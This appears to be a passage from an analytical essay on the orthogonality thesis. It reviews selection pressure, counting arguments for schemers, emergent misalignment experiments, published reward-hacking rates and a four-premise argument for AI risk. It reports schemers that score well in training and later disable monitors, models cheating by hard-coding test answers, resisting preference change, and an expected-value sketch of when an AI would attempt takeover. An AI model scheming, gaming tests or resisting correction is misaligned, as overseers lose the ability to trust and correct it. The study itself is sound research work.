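If competition rewards growth, the most intelligent agents may not win. A commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* pointed to ants, which do extremely well because they suit their surroundings. Small programs could copy themselves using very few resources and take useful mechanisms from their competitors much more reliably than DNA allows. Huge numbers of these programs, all changing quickly, might beat a few very clever agents.

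Doubling times show why this is a serious possibility. If simple agents double in number every day and clever ones every two days, then after 20 days each simple agent has about a million descendants and each clever one about a thousand. Each clever agent would then have to be about a thousand times as effective as a simple one to keep up.

The post's author answered that ants aren't competing with us for control of the long-term future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This reply is fair only if success is measured by control rather than population. Even then, it shows only that intelligence can be an advantage in some contests. Carlsmith doubts that competitiveness is a single scale, since A can beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A. The winner can also depend on the setting, as when a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to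 it on land.

A world overrun by simple replicators would count against Land, who expects selection to favour ever more intelligence. It would be little evidence for or against the prevalence claim, which is about the goals of agents above some level of intelligence, because the few clever agents left in such a world might have any goals.

### Winning early

Selection also takes time, and one agent might end the competition before the slower types die out. In the example with a 1% advantage, the slower type still outnumbers the faster by about 32 to 1 after 347 generations, halfway to the point where their numbers are equal. If the slower agents are paperclip maximizers and understand what is happening, they have a strong reason to destroy their rivals while they still can.

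*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls this the strongest objection to its argument. It replies that an agent which has defeated everyone must still stay intelligent, because it has to look out for new dangers, repair itself and police its own descendants. That is true, but a paperclip maximizer would do these things anyway to protect its paperclips. The need to stay intelligent puts pressure on its goal only if there are rivals with other goals that it could lose to.

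A maximizer that has beaten its rivals could face new ones among its own helpers. A commenter on *Paperclips Can't Fight Back* noted that a maximizer which fills space with independent minds must first make sure they all keep wanting paperclips, whatever they run into. Copying a stored goal accurately takes few resources, but keeping a distant and highly intelligent helper loyal may take many more. If a few helpers drift towards valuing their own growth and therefore multiply faster, competition begins again inside the maximizer's territory. The maximizer would have to detect them within the first few generations, while they were still rare.

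The author of *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists five results that would count against the post's view. Only two are about competition. One is that agents which optimize for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals in complex environments. The other is that a single agent locks in a narrow goal before selection can act, and by then the news would be of little use to anyone. The remaining three are about stability:

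- Increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes of ontology.
- Self-modifying systems protect whatever goals they inherited.
- Reflection does not tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or in AI systems.

Researchers could already test whether narrow goals win or lose, at least on a small scale, by letting programs with different goals compete for computing time. The programs would need equal abilities and equal patience, or the experiment would measure differences in those instead. A commenter who broadly agreed with the post still had trouble making its claim concrete enough to bet on.

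### Evolved minds and designed ones

Much of the case for selection relies on the example of living things. The LessWrong post *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* argues that every agent's only ultimate goal is to exist in a competitive world, and that our sense of having other purposes is an illusion left by evolution. This confuses what selection favours with what an agent wants. Selection has favoured people who have surviving children, yet many people use contraception, and some enter monasteries.

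Humans are awkward evidence for Land's side too. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* suggests that old drives broadened as our ancestors became more intelligent, so that an urge to explore the next valley turned into cosmology and a desire for status led to rockets. That may be so, but the post's examples also include people who ruin their lives over chess, a narrow goal with some very intelligent devotees. Human history shows that intelligent creatures can move a long way from the goals that selection favoured, but not that they converge on intelligence as a goal.

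*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* draws nearly the opposite lesson from biology. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies. Natural selection has therefore given it internal stand-ins for selection, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. More elaborate stand-ins, including fear and foresight, came later, and together they don't reduce to one score that the animal maximizes. Because organisms also competed for food and mates, many evolved a drive to dominate others.

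According to the paper, language models have no such history. They don't maintain themselves and would stop if the electricity failed. People keep the models that are useful to them, which favours submissive and even sycophantic systems. The paper concludes that we need not worry about AI systems wanting to enslave or exterminate us.

This is a good reason not to expect an AI to have inherited an ape's desire for status. It is a weaker reason to expect an AI to leave us alone, because a paperclip maximizer would take control of resources even without a desire for power. The paper rejects that possibility on different grounds, arguing that no physical computer could work out the value of every possible outcome for a realistic goal. But an agent can act on rough estimates instead, just as a chess program can win without examining every possible game.

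The paper's account also depends on people continuing to do the selecting. If AI agents could earn money, rent their own computers and start new copies, those that were best at keeping themselves running would become more common, whether or not anyone found them useful. That would be much closer to natural selection, and a drive for self-preservation could spread even if no designer intended it.

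Human selection may not be reassuring either, because AI that is useful to a competing company may be harmful to everyone else. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will produce AI agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. A company that insists on a cautious system, for example, may lose business to one that doesn't.

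Variation arises differently in designed minds than in evolved ones. Animals pass on their genes with random errors, and selection acts on the resulting variation. Computers can correct nearly all copying errors, so copies of a program might have almost no accidental variation for selection to act on. Most of the variation among today's AI systems comes from developers, who alter their models on purpose and keep the versions that do best in training and in the market.

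## Which goals AI training tends to produce

The training and tests that developers use to shape a language model don't directly measure its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. For today's AI systems, the prevalence claim is that training seldom gives highly intelligent models a certain kind of final goal, such as one that leaves no room for people.

### Same score, different goals

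Training begins with a network whose weights are random. In pre-training, the network predicts the next word in a huge collection of text, and an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right word more probable. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and SGD changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

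The grader scores what the model does, whatever its reasons. Even on simple tasks, this can lead to what the US standards agency NIST calls "reward hacking", in which reinforcement learning finds a solution that scores well but that the developers never intended. Suppose a coding model passes its tests 40% of the time when it writes a proper program, and 90% when it cheats by hard-coding the expected answers. If each round of training scales the frequency of each strategy in proportion to its success rate, the odds of cheating are multiplied by 2.25 per round. A model that starts by cheating in 1% of attempts would cheat in 57% after six rounds and 97% after ten. If it never cheated at the start, there would be no cheating for the algorithm to reinforce, so the result depends on the starting model as well as the grader.

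Even a perfect grader doesn't determine which goal a model learns. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) gives the example of a model rewarded for collecting gold coins. If coins are the only round gold things in training, a model that wants round gold things scores just as well as one that wants coins, and so does one that wants the reward itself. A fourth model might want as many paperclips as possible in the long run, and collect coins only because it expects a high score to protect its goal and bring it power later. Carlsmith calls this kind of model a schemer. It has to understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the current task, and expect to gain by scoring well.

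The four models would act differently only in new situations:

| Final goal | In training | When gold rings appear | When the score is easy to alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold coins | Collects coins | Ignores the rings | Leaves the score alone |
| Round gold things | Collects coins | Collects the rings too | Leaves the score alone |
| Reward | Collects coins | Ignores the rings, which earn nothing | Alters the score |
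| Paperclips in the long run | Collects coins | Does what its developers would like to see | Does the same, until it no longer needs their approval |

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a "behavioural selection model" in 2025 to predict which motives training will favour. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that the model is a way to find patterns of thought that training keeps because of the behaviour they produce. One such pattern aims at reward or at being kept, and another is a schemer's. The third is a "kludge", a collection of separate urges that happen to score well in training, such as flattering the user and hard-coding test answers. At their best, all three produce the same behaviour in training. After release, a schemer might disable the systems that monitor it, while a kludge is unlikely to pursue any plan very different from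 what it did in training.

According to the post, the model leaves out the effect of an AI's own reflection, which might be the main cause of the AI's motives. The post also predicts that AI systems will pick up motives from one another once they are stable enough to have something like a culture. Both would happen partly after training, so a forecast based on training alone could be accurate for a new AI but no longer hold a year later.

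### Counting the goals that fit

If many goals fit the training, perhaps training will tend to produce the most numerous kind. Carlsmith sets out this "counting argument" for expecting schemers. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well, such as getting coins or something very close to coins. A schemer can want paperclips, staples, happiness or almost anything else, as long as its goal is long-term. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

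Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on this strict version, because SGD might favour one class of model over another. Similarly, if Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we still can't tell where he ate without knowing which food he likes. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, on which there simply seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason to think training would avoid it. He concedes that this argument is not especially principled.

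People use the same form of argument about human survival. In the version that the 2026 essay *counting arguments in ai safety* describes, a superintelligence's goals will come from somewhere in a vast space of possible goals, and only a tiny fraction of those are compatible with our survival. Miles's question about why we should expect to hit such a small target has the same form.

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Suppose a network is trained on 992 of the 100 million four-digit addition problems. Each remaining problem could have any of 19,999 answers, so almost every function that fits the 992 gets nearly all the others wrong. By the logic of counting, the network should memorize its examples and fail on everything else, but such networks do generalize to new problems.

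Training can also reach the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on their training data and badly on anything new. These networks classified nearly all their training examples correctly but scored less than 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training passed close to these networks but produced one that scored 98.5%.

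Belrose and Pope object that counting goals relies on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we treat every orientation of a die as equally likely, we should expect it to come to rest on a corner about as often as on a face. Counting goals has the same problem, because we have no basis for deciding whether "wants coins" and "wants coins except on Tuesdays" should get equal probability. Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less.

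The parody is a good argument against treating every goal as equally likely, but it gives weaker support for expecting the intended goal. A network that has learned addition gives the right answers to new sums, but a model with the goal of collecting round gold things also does well in new levels if the only such things are coins. Belrose and Pope cite evidence that models often still succeed on data that look fairly different from their training data. Still, good results on new tasks are evidence for the intended goal only if other goals would have led to worse results.

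They also doubt that a network has goals to count, because they think it learns many context-dependent habits and a "goal" is only our summary of them. They imagine a hospital program that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They argue that if the program considered more plans, it would find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than start plotting to blackmail the hospital. The example is a fair reason not to assume that any score inside a machine is its final goal, but treating a system that plans flexibly across many settings as wanting something may still be the easiest way to predict what it does.

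### Weighing them instead

Several commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay answered that one can count goals properly by first giving each a weight, *w*, for how readily training would find it. The chance that training settles on goal g is then:

P(g) = w(g) / (the sum of *w* over all goals that fit the training)

Suppose each extra bit in a goal's description halves its weight. If 1,024 unintended goals fit the training data and each takes ten bits more than the intended goal, their combined weight equals that of the intended goal, so training has a 50% chance of producing the intended one. With a million unintended goals, each still ten bits longer, that chance falls to about 0.1%. But if each of the million takes 30 extra bits, the chance is 99.9%. The number of goals matters, but we can't draw conclusions from it without the weights, which nobody has measured.

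The commenters disagreed about which goals the weighting favours. One argued that simplicity favours odd goals, because a program that takes its goal from whatever happens to be in memory is shorter than one that specifies "helpfulness". The simplest goal might be something like "blackness", which would be no better for us. Another asked whether counting possible goals still added anything to the argument. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 60%.

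The second commenter cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to seek the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels. This is encouraging for goals that show up in behaviour. But the agent was far too simple to scheme, and, as the first commenter said, an agent that schemes scores well whatever it wants, so extra levels would not rule out any long-term goal it might have.

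Carlsmith thinks simplicity makes only a small difference. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept takes up a millionth of the model's capacity, so replacing one with something simpler frees very little. A capable model also needs a concept of what its developers want, whatever its own goal is. Making that its own goal requires only connecting the concept to its motives.

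The route that training takes may matter more. SGD makes small changes, each of which has to improve the score. When a model first understands that it is in training, its goal will probably be slightly wrong, and SGD will move it towards some nearby goal that gets the highest score. Since so many long-term goals would motivate scheming, Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that one of them is nearby. For example, a model that wants coins in this episode could become one that wants coins for all time. But a model halfway between the two may score no better than before, in which case SGD would have no gradient to follow. Early training has also moved the model towards the intended goal, so that goal should be close as well. He does not regard either consideration as decisive.

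Developers then choose which models to keep, but this selection can make a goal rare only if the goal affects something they can observe. Suppose that of 1,000 trained models, 100 misbehave openly and 10 are schemers. A test catches 95 of the first group and none of the second, and developers discard the models it catches, leaving 905. The share that misbehaves openly falls from 10% to about 0.6%, while the share of schemers rises slightly, from 1% to 1.1%.

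### When a narrow lesson spreads

Fine-tuning experiments let researchers see which of several possible lessons a model learns. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model could have learned only to write bad code, but it also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other things, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to a broader set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

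*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that the effect is not limited to code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Each set of incorrect advice made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded bad answers, had a similar effect. The grader's scores carry much less information than written examples, so Wang and colleagues suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

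They looked for that representation by comparing the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues did something similar with four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), producing misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features responsible, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

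A model that has read many such stories may learn to act like a villain more easily than it learns one isolated bad habit. Nadaf tested this on a model with 14 billion parameters. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he found a pattern of activity that distinguished reckless speakers from careful ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice then made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned, but when he blocked the pattern throughout the fine-tuning, no answers were misaligned. Blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the pattern to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

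There are two reasons for caution. Blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so blocking it did not separate the narrow behaviour from the broad one. And when Nadaf fine-tuned this model on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% when fine-tuned on the harmless "educational" version. Betley and colleagues found the reverse in a much larger model.

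Other researchers have tried to make a model learn only the narrow lesson. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues varied how the learning rate rose and fell as a model trained on risky financial advice. None of their schedules produced a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere.

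In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models on unsafe medical or sports advice and compared how often each gave unsafe answers on that subject and on others. When they converted the rates to a statistical scale, the results for each pair of subjects fell close to one line, whatever the model. Changing the learning rate or adding standard penalties on large weights mostly moved a model along this line, so these changes usually reduced unsafe answers on other subjects only by also reducing them on the subject used in training.

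Updating only the last three layers of the network made the line flatter. For medical advice spreading to home repairs, the slope was 0.37, compared with 0.63 for updating only the first three. If both lines passed through 50% on both subjects, a rise in unsafe medical answers to 84% would raise unsafe repair advice to about 74% on the steeper line and 64% on the flatter one. A narrower lesson is therefore possible, but ordinary training doesn't produce it. The method did not work for flattery, which spread almost completely to other subjects whichever layers were updated.

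The starting model also matters because a bad lesson seems to spread further when the model learns it in a role close to its default character. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers gave a model a role, such as "Playful Mentor", and trained it to cheat for reward in that role. The cheating stayed partly confined to the role, with a "narrowness" of 18.5 points. When they first trained the role to answer ordinary web text as the model's default character would, narrowness fell to about zero.

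These results fit neither side of the counting debate very well. As Belrose and Pope said, models do not pick at random from all the lessons that fit the training data, but they can favour a lesson that nobody wanted. If the favoured patterns come from characters in human writing, a pure desire for paperclips should be rare, because few people write about characters who have one. Cruelty and a wish for power would be more common. Kindness might be too, and Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

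### Preferences that grow more alike

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for goals that nobody had set out to train. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, reversing the order of the options in some questions. They used the answers to estimate each outcome's average utility and how much that utility varied. If the average utilities of two outcomes differ by one standard deviation of their combined variation, for instance, a language model should choose the one with the higher average about 84% of the time.

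Larger models had more consistent preferences. A model choosing at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in less than 1%. On open-ended questions, these models also named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

Some of these preferences were unpleasant. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were more opposed to gaining power by force, with some exceptions. More capable models were also less willing to accept futures in which their preferences had changed, as the argument for goal preservation predicts.

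As models became more capable, their preferences became more similar. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data caused this, and companies also train their assistants to behave in similar ways, so the trend may not show that intelligence itself leads minds to the same goals. To separate the effects of intelligence and data, researchers would have to train models of different abilities on one collection of text, then repeat the experiment with a very different collection. If all the most capable models from both collections ended up with the same preferences, the case for convergence would be much stronger.

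Consistent answers are also not quite the same as goals. Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked models what they preferred, and a model may answer as the helpful character it has learned to play. They could predict the preferences from the models' internal activity, so the answers are not just random. But a model playing a character could also answer consistently, and we would still need to know what it does when a real choice conflicts with that character.

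### How much cheating varies

Recent tests of AI agents record their behavior as well as their stated goals. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published how often different models cheated in 25 scenarios. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives much higher rates for xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

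The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so training a capable agent doesn't have to produce frequent cheating. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates, which suggests that the developer's methods matter a great deal. But the comparison doesn't show which methods matter, because the models differ in size, data and ability as well as in safety training, and a model that can easily do a task properly has less reason to cheat. A better experiment would train copies of one model with different graders.

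Low rates of cheating can still add up. If an agent with a 0.8% rate had 100 independent chances to cheat, it would cheat at least once about 55% of the time. With a 4.1% rate, it would do so over 98% of the time. Actual rates may also be higher than tests suggest. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to search its test records for cheating, and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds because the model can miss cases.

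Cheating also has several possible motives. An agent might want a high score, want to look successful, habitually take shortcuts, or be trying to get through training with some other goal intact. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models wrote an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. This makes deliberate concealment less likely in those episodes. It doesn't show whether the models wanted the score for its own sake, since a student who copies an answer may want the grade, the degree, or only to finish sooner.

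*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is pursuing a goal. If that is right, researchers can't establish how common a final goal is simply by counting the models that have it. Developers could still ask which description of a model best predicts its behavior in new circumstances. In the video game, researchers found out what the agent had learned by moving the coin away from the right-hand end. The same method should expose many mistaken goals in language models, but a schemer that recognized the test would behave as its developers wanted.

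## Which of the three claims the argument for AI risk depends on

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe could still hold if some goals were impossible, if no goal were permanent, or if dangerous goals were less likely than safe ones. Many objections to the orthogonality thesis could therefore be correct without weakening this argument much.

### Four premises

Call a final goal dangerous if a powerful agent that pursued it competently would leave no room for people. In the weakest form that still supports its conclusion, the argument has four premises:

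1. A highly capable AI could have at least one dangerous goal.
2. The methods people actually use to develop AI have a non-negligible chance of producing a highly capable AI with such a goal.
3. That AI would keep a dangerous goal for long enough to do great harm.
4. Pursuing the goal would lead the AI to use power in ways that are catastrophic for people.

Only the first premise comes from the orthogonality thesis, and a single dangerous goal is enough to make it true. The philosopher Christian Tarsney makes similarly limited use of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, taking it to mean only that high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular goal, such as human welfare or a dislike of power. The second premise implies the first, so the argument doesn't strictly need both. I include the first because some critics reject it, and the argument would fail if they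 were right about every dangerous goal.

The second premise doesn't require dangerous goals to be common. Suppose training gives an AI a dangerous goal 2% of the time. If developers build 50 such AIs and the chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one has a dangerous goal. Tarsney supports this step with "alignment difficulty", the claim that it is hard to be confident, before releasing an agent, that it has the right goals. He thinks it is unclear whether this claim will turn out to be true.

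The third premise is about keeping some dangerous goal, not necessarily the same one, because an AI that switched from paperclips to staples would be no safer. The goal doesn't have to last forever, since some harm is permanent. A paperclip maximizer could kill everyone before its goal changed. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano says that recent incidents with AI agents did very little harm, but that similar behaviour by very powerful systems might cause "irreversible harms".

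The estimated risk is the product of the probabilities of the last three premises, each assuming the earlier ones are true. If these were 10%, 90% and 20%, the risk would be 1.8%. An objection that halved one of these probabilities would halve the risk, but to defeat the argument it would have to bring one of them close to zero.

### When an AI would seek power

None of the possibility, stability and prevalence claims settles the fourth premise. Bostrom supports it with a second thesis, instrumental convergence, according to which agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means. Tarsney describes three ways in which a superhuman AI that wanted power could be catastrophic. It might leave humanity powerless, which could be a catastrophe in itself. It might use its power to pursue a final goal that destroys us. Or it might enslave or kill people while gaining power, so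 that they could not threaten its power later.

He then tests the idea that most agents want power by imagining agents that score the possible outcomes at random. Absolute power lets an agent bring about any outcome with certainty, so an agent that maximizes its expected score could do no better than to have it, and would find nearly absolute power almost as attractive.

Smaller amounts of power are harder to compare. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and can either rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make any one of them three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should take the first option, because the second leaves an 8% chance of that outcome. An agent that only wants one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 25% chance of getting it instead of 11%. Neither option offers more power in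 a sense that would let us predict the choice of an agent whose goals we don't know.

Whether an AI would try to take over the world also depends on what it expects if it doesn't try. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI and a failed attempt is worth 0. If it expects 0.6 from continuing to work for people, it should try only when its chance of success is above 60%. If it expects only 0.01, a chance just above 1% is enough. A paperclip maximizer in charge of one factory is closer to the second case, because the factory's output is a tiny fraction of what it could make from a whole planet.

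A commenter on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* doubted that intelligence leads agents to seek resources. AlphaZero, a program that plays games such as Go, uses whatever processing power people give it but doesn't seek more. The physicist Edward Witten has devoted himself to research and hasn't amassed resources the way Jeff Bezos has. Another commenter replied that AlphaZero isn't intelligent enough to seek resources and that people tend to share one another's values. The examples show that a very capable agent need not seek more resources, but they are weak evidence about an agent with an open-ended goal like making paperclips.

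Tarsney also notes that an agent might be averse to seeking power as such. If we knew nothing about an agent, we would have no reason to think this aversion more likely than an attraction to power. But developers can try to train their models to have this aversion, and Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals. The fourth premise, like the second, therefore depends partly on training.

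### What the objections would have to show

The table lists the main objections from earlier sections and compares what each would have to show with what it does show.

| Objection | Claim it supports | What would defeat the argument | Does it succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some goals are contradictory, too large to store, or about the agent's own intelligence | Possibility | Every dangerous goal is like this | No. Making paperclips is not |
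| Anyone who understands morality must act on it | Possibility | Every AI able to do great harm would understand morality, and morality would protect us | No. A machine can predict and plan without moral motives |
| General intelligence includes reflecting on one's goals (Müller and Cannon) | Possibility or stability | No AI without this ability could do catastrophic harm, and those with it would drop dangerous goals in time | No. They accept that AI without it could do great damage |
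| Agents change their goals to win trust or survive (Miller and colleagues) | Stability | The changes come early and protect people | Not in general. A dominant AI has little reason to change |
| New ontologies alter old goals (Taylor) | Stability | The altered goals leave room for people | No. Most of the changes affect borderline cases |
| Competition removes narrow goals (*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*) | Prevalence | Competition acts in time, and the winners spare us | No. The essay doesn't claim that they would |
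| AI lacks the evolved drive to dominate (*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*) | Prevalence | AI would not seek power for any other reason | No. Power is useful for many goals |
| Counting possible goals is no guide to training (Belrose and Pope) | Prevalence | Training seldom produces dangerous goals | Not alone. It removes one reason for expecting them |
| Developers want safe goals, which may be as easy to build as others (*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*) | Prevalence | This is true of the methods that all leading developers use | It could, but nobody has shown it |

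To be reassuring, a proof that some goals are impossible has to cover all the dangerous ones that training might otherwise produce. Geraschenko, on Arbital, expected that there could be theorems showing that enough cognitive power restricts an agent's goals in some way. If there were a million conceivable goals, a proof that highly capable agents cannot have 99% of them would leave 10,000. If training tends to produce only 50 goals, all among those 10,000, the theorem would make no difference to the AI systems we get. A much weaker theorem could be far more reassuring if the few goals it ruled out included every dangerous goal within training's reach.

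Redefining intelligence doesn't answer the argument either, because its four premises are only about capability. Müller and Cannon conclude that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do significant damage if people design or use it badly, and that this is perhaps a catastrophic risk. They deny that such a system would be a general superintelligence, but the premises could still be true of it.

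An objection about stability has to show that dangerous goals disappear quickly. An AI with a 1% chance of losing its goal each month has an 89% chance of still having it after a year. For 99% of such AIs to lose the goal within a year, the monthly chance would have to be about 32%. What replaces the goal also matters. If every AI with a dangerous goal dropped it within a week, but half then adopted another, the danger would fall only by half.

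An objection about prevalence has to address the methods that developers actually use. Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, argues that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to secure complete control over its reward if it is confident it can, which would require blocking human control. He discusses three possible solutions: making agents pessimistic, having them imitate people, and making them short-sighted. All three seem to make the system less capable, so companies in a race would be tempted to avoid them.

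Suppose nine out of ten powerful AIs came from a method that produces a dangerous goal one time in a million, and the tenth came from a method that does so one time in 20. Only about one AI in 200 would have a dangerous goal overall, but the chance would be one in 20 for each AI from the riskier method. We could learn nothing about those AIs from evidence about the safer method.

The objection about what developers want has the best chance of succeeding of any in the table. It addresses the right process, and nearly all developers would prefer not to destroy the world. But wanting an AI to have a safe goal is not enough if developers can't tell which goal their training has produced.

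### From possible to likely

Some people who warn about AI make the opposite mistake and treat the possibility of dangerous goals as evidence that they are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* calls this a "motte and bailey" argument, in which someone makes a bold claim but retreats to a more easily defended one when challenged. Here, the easily defended claim is that an intelligent AI could have almost any goal. The essay describes two bolder claims. The first is the plausible claim that there is a substantial chance of AI being unfriendly. The second, much harder to defend, is that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, so an AI's goals are nearly certain to be bad for us.

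The essay gives examples from published work. One paper on protecting the world's food supply cites Bostrom for the statement that an AI's goals would be "essentially arbitrary". The philosopher William MacAskill, describing the scenario most closely associated with *Superintelligence*, writes that an AI's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. Neither statement follows from the claim that strange goals are possible.

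The essay also lists reasons why capable AI might tend to have acceptable goals. For example, an AI might be unable to model social behaviour well without some real sense of social responsibility, or developers might build systems that perform limited services instead of pursuing open-ended goals. The essay takes no position on how likely these are, but the orthogonality thesis gives us no reason to dismiss them.

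In the discussion that followed, Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, replied that the orthogonality thesis is only one small part of the case for concern and that he had hardly ever seen anyone rely on it alone. A critic cited Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Bryan Caplan as a counterexample. Yudkowsky had listed orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the possibility of rapid gains in capability, and concluded that unfriendly AI was a critical problem. The critic objected that all of this could be true even if safe AI is easy to build and everyone builds it. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had immediately added that there were further reasons why the problem might be hard. That is a fair defence of Yudkowsky, though one reader admitted to having thought until then that the thesis was the main reason researchers were worried.

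How much the orthogonality thesis should change someone's mind depends on what they believed before. Someone who is 90% sure that high intelligence guarantees good goals, and would otherwise put the chance of a dangerous AI at 10%, has an overall estimate of 1%. If the arguments for orthogonality convince them that there is no guarantee, their estimate should rise to 10%. Someone who never believed in the guarantee, and also puts the chance at 10%, should not change their estimate. Only evidence about how people build AI could justify raising it to 60%.

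Geraschenko objects to the same jump when he complains that the thesis is either true but useless or useful but implausible. A paperclip maximizer is one of the possible minds, but a useful claim would be about the minds people are likely to build, and that claim needs its own evidence. He wanted researchers to narrow down the space of possible minds and work out which part of it to aim for.

Bostrom warns against this jump in his footnote about what would be easy in practice. The warning covers any "arbitrary or human-respecting" final goal, so the thesis doesn't imply that a laboratory could easily build either a paperclip maximizer or an AI that cares about people.

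### Good goals have to pass the same tests

Yudkowsky values the thesis partly because it gives reason for hope. If almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, it is possible to build a nice AI. It is also possible to fail, and an AI with the wrong goals would not decide on its own to be nice.

People who hope for safe AI therefore have to defend their own versions of the first three premises. A highly capable AI must be able to have a good goal, actual development must be likely to produce one, and the goal must last. The second premise requires at least one practical method for choosing the AI's goal. Yudkowsky calls this "value loadability" and treats it as a separate claim from orthogonality.

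Geraschenko didn't find orthogonality a convincing reason to believe that an arbitrarily powerful agent could share humanity's values. He suggested arguing instead that humanity could "grow up" to have arbitrarily high cognitive power. This is a more promising starting point because we already know that humans can have human values, though those values might change as humanity's cognitive power grows.

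A good goal usually has to last much longer than a bad one. A dangerous AI might need only a year to do permanent harm, but people might depend on a safe AI for generations. With the same 1% monthly chance of loss, an AI would have only a 30% chance of keeping a good goal for ten years and about a 0.2% chance of keeping it for 50. For a 99% chance of keeping it for 50 years, the monthly chance of loss would have to be about one in 60,000. We therefore might not be able to count on a bad goal disappearing before it does harm, even if goals are too unstable for us to rely on a good one.

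People could improve these odds by checking the AI and correcting any change they noticed, as long as it still let them. Timing could also help, since *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests that if friendly AI gets a decent head start, later paperclip maximizers will have very little chance of taking over.

### Why most failures of orthogonality would be bad news

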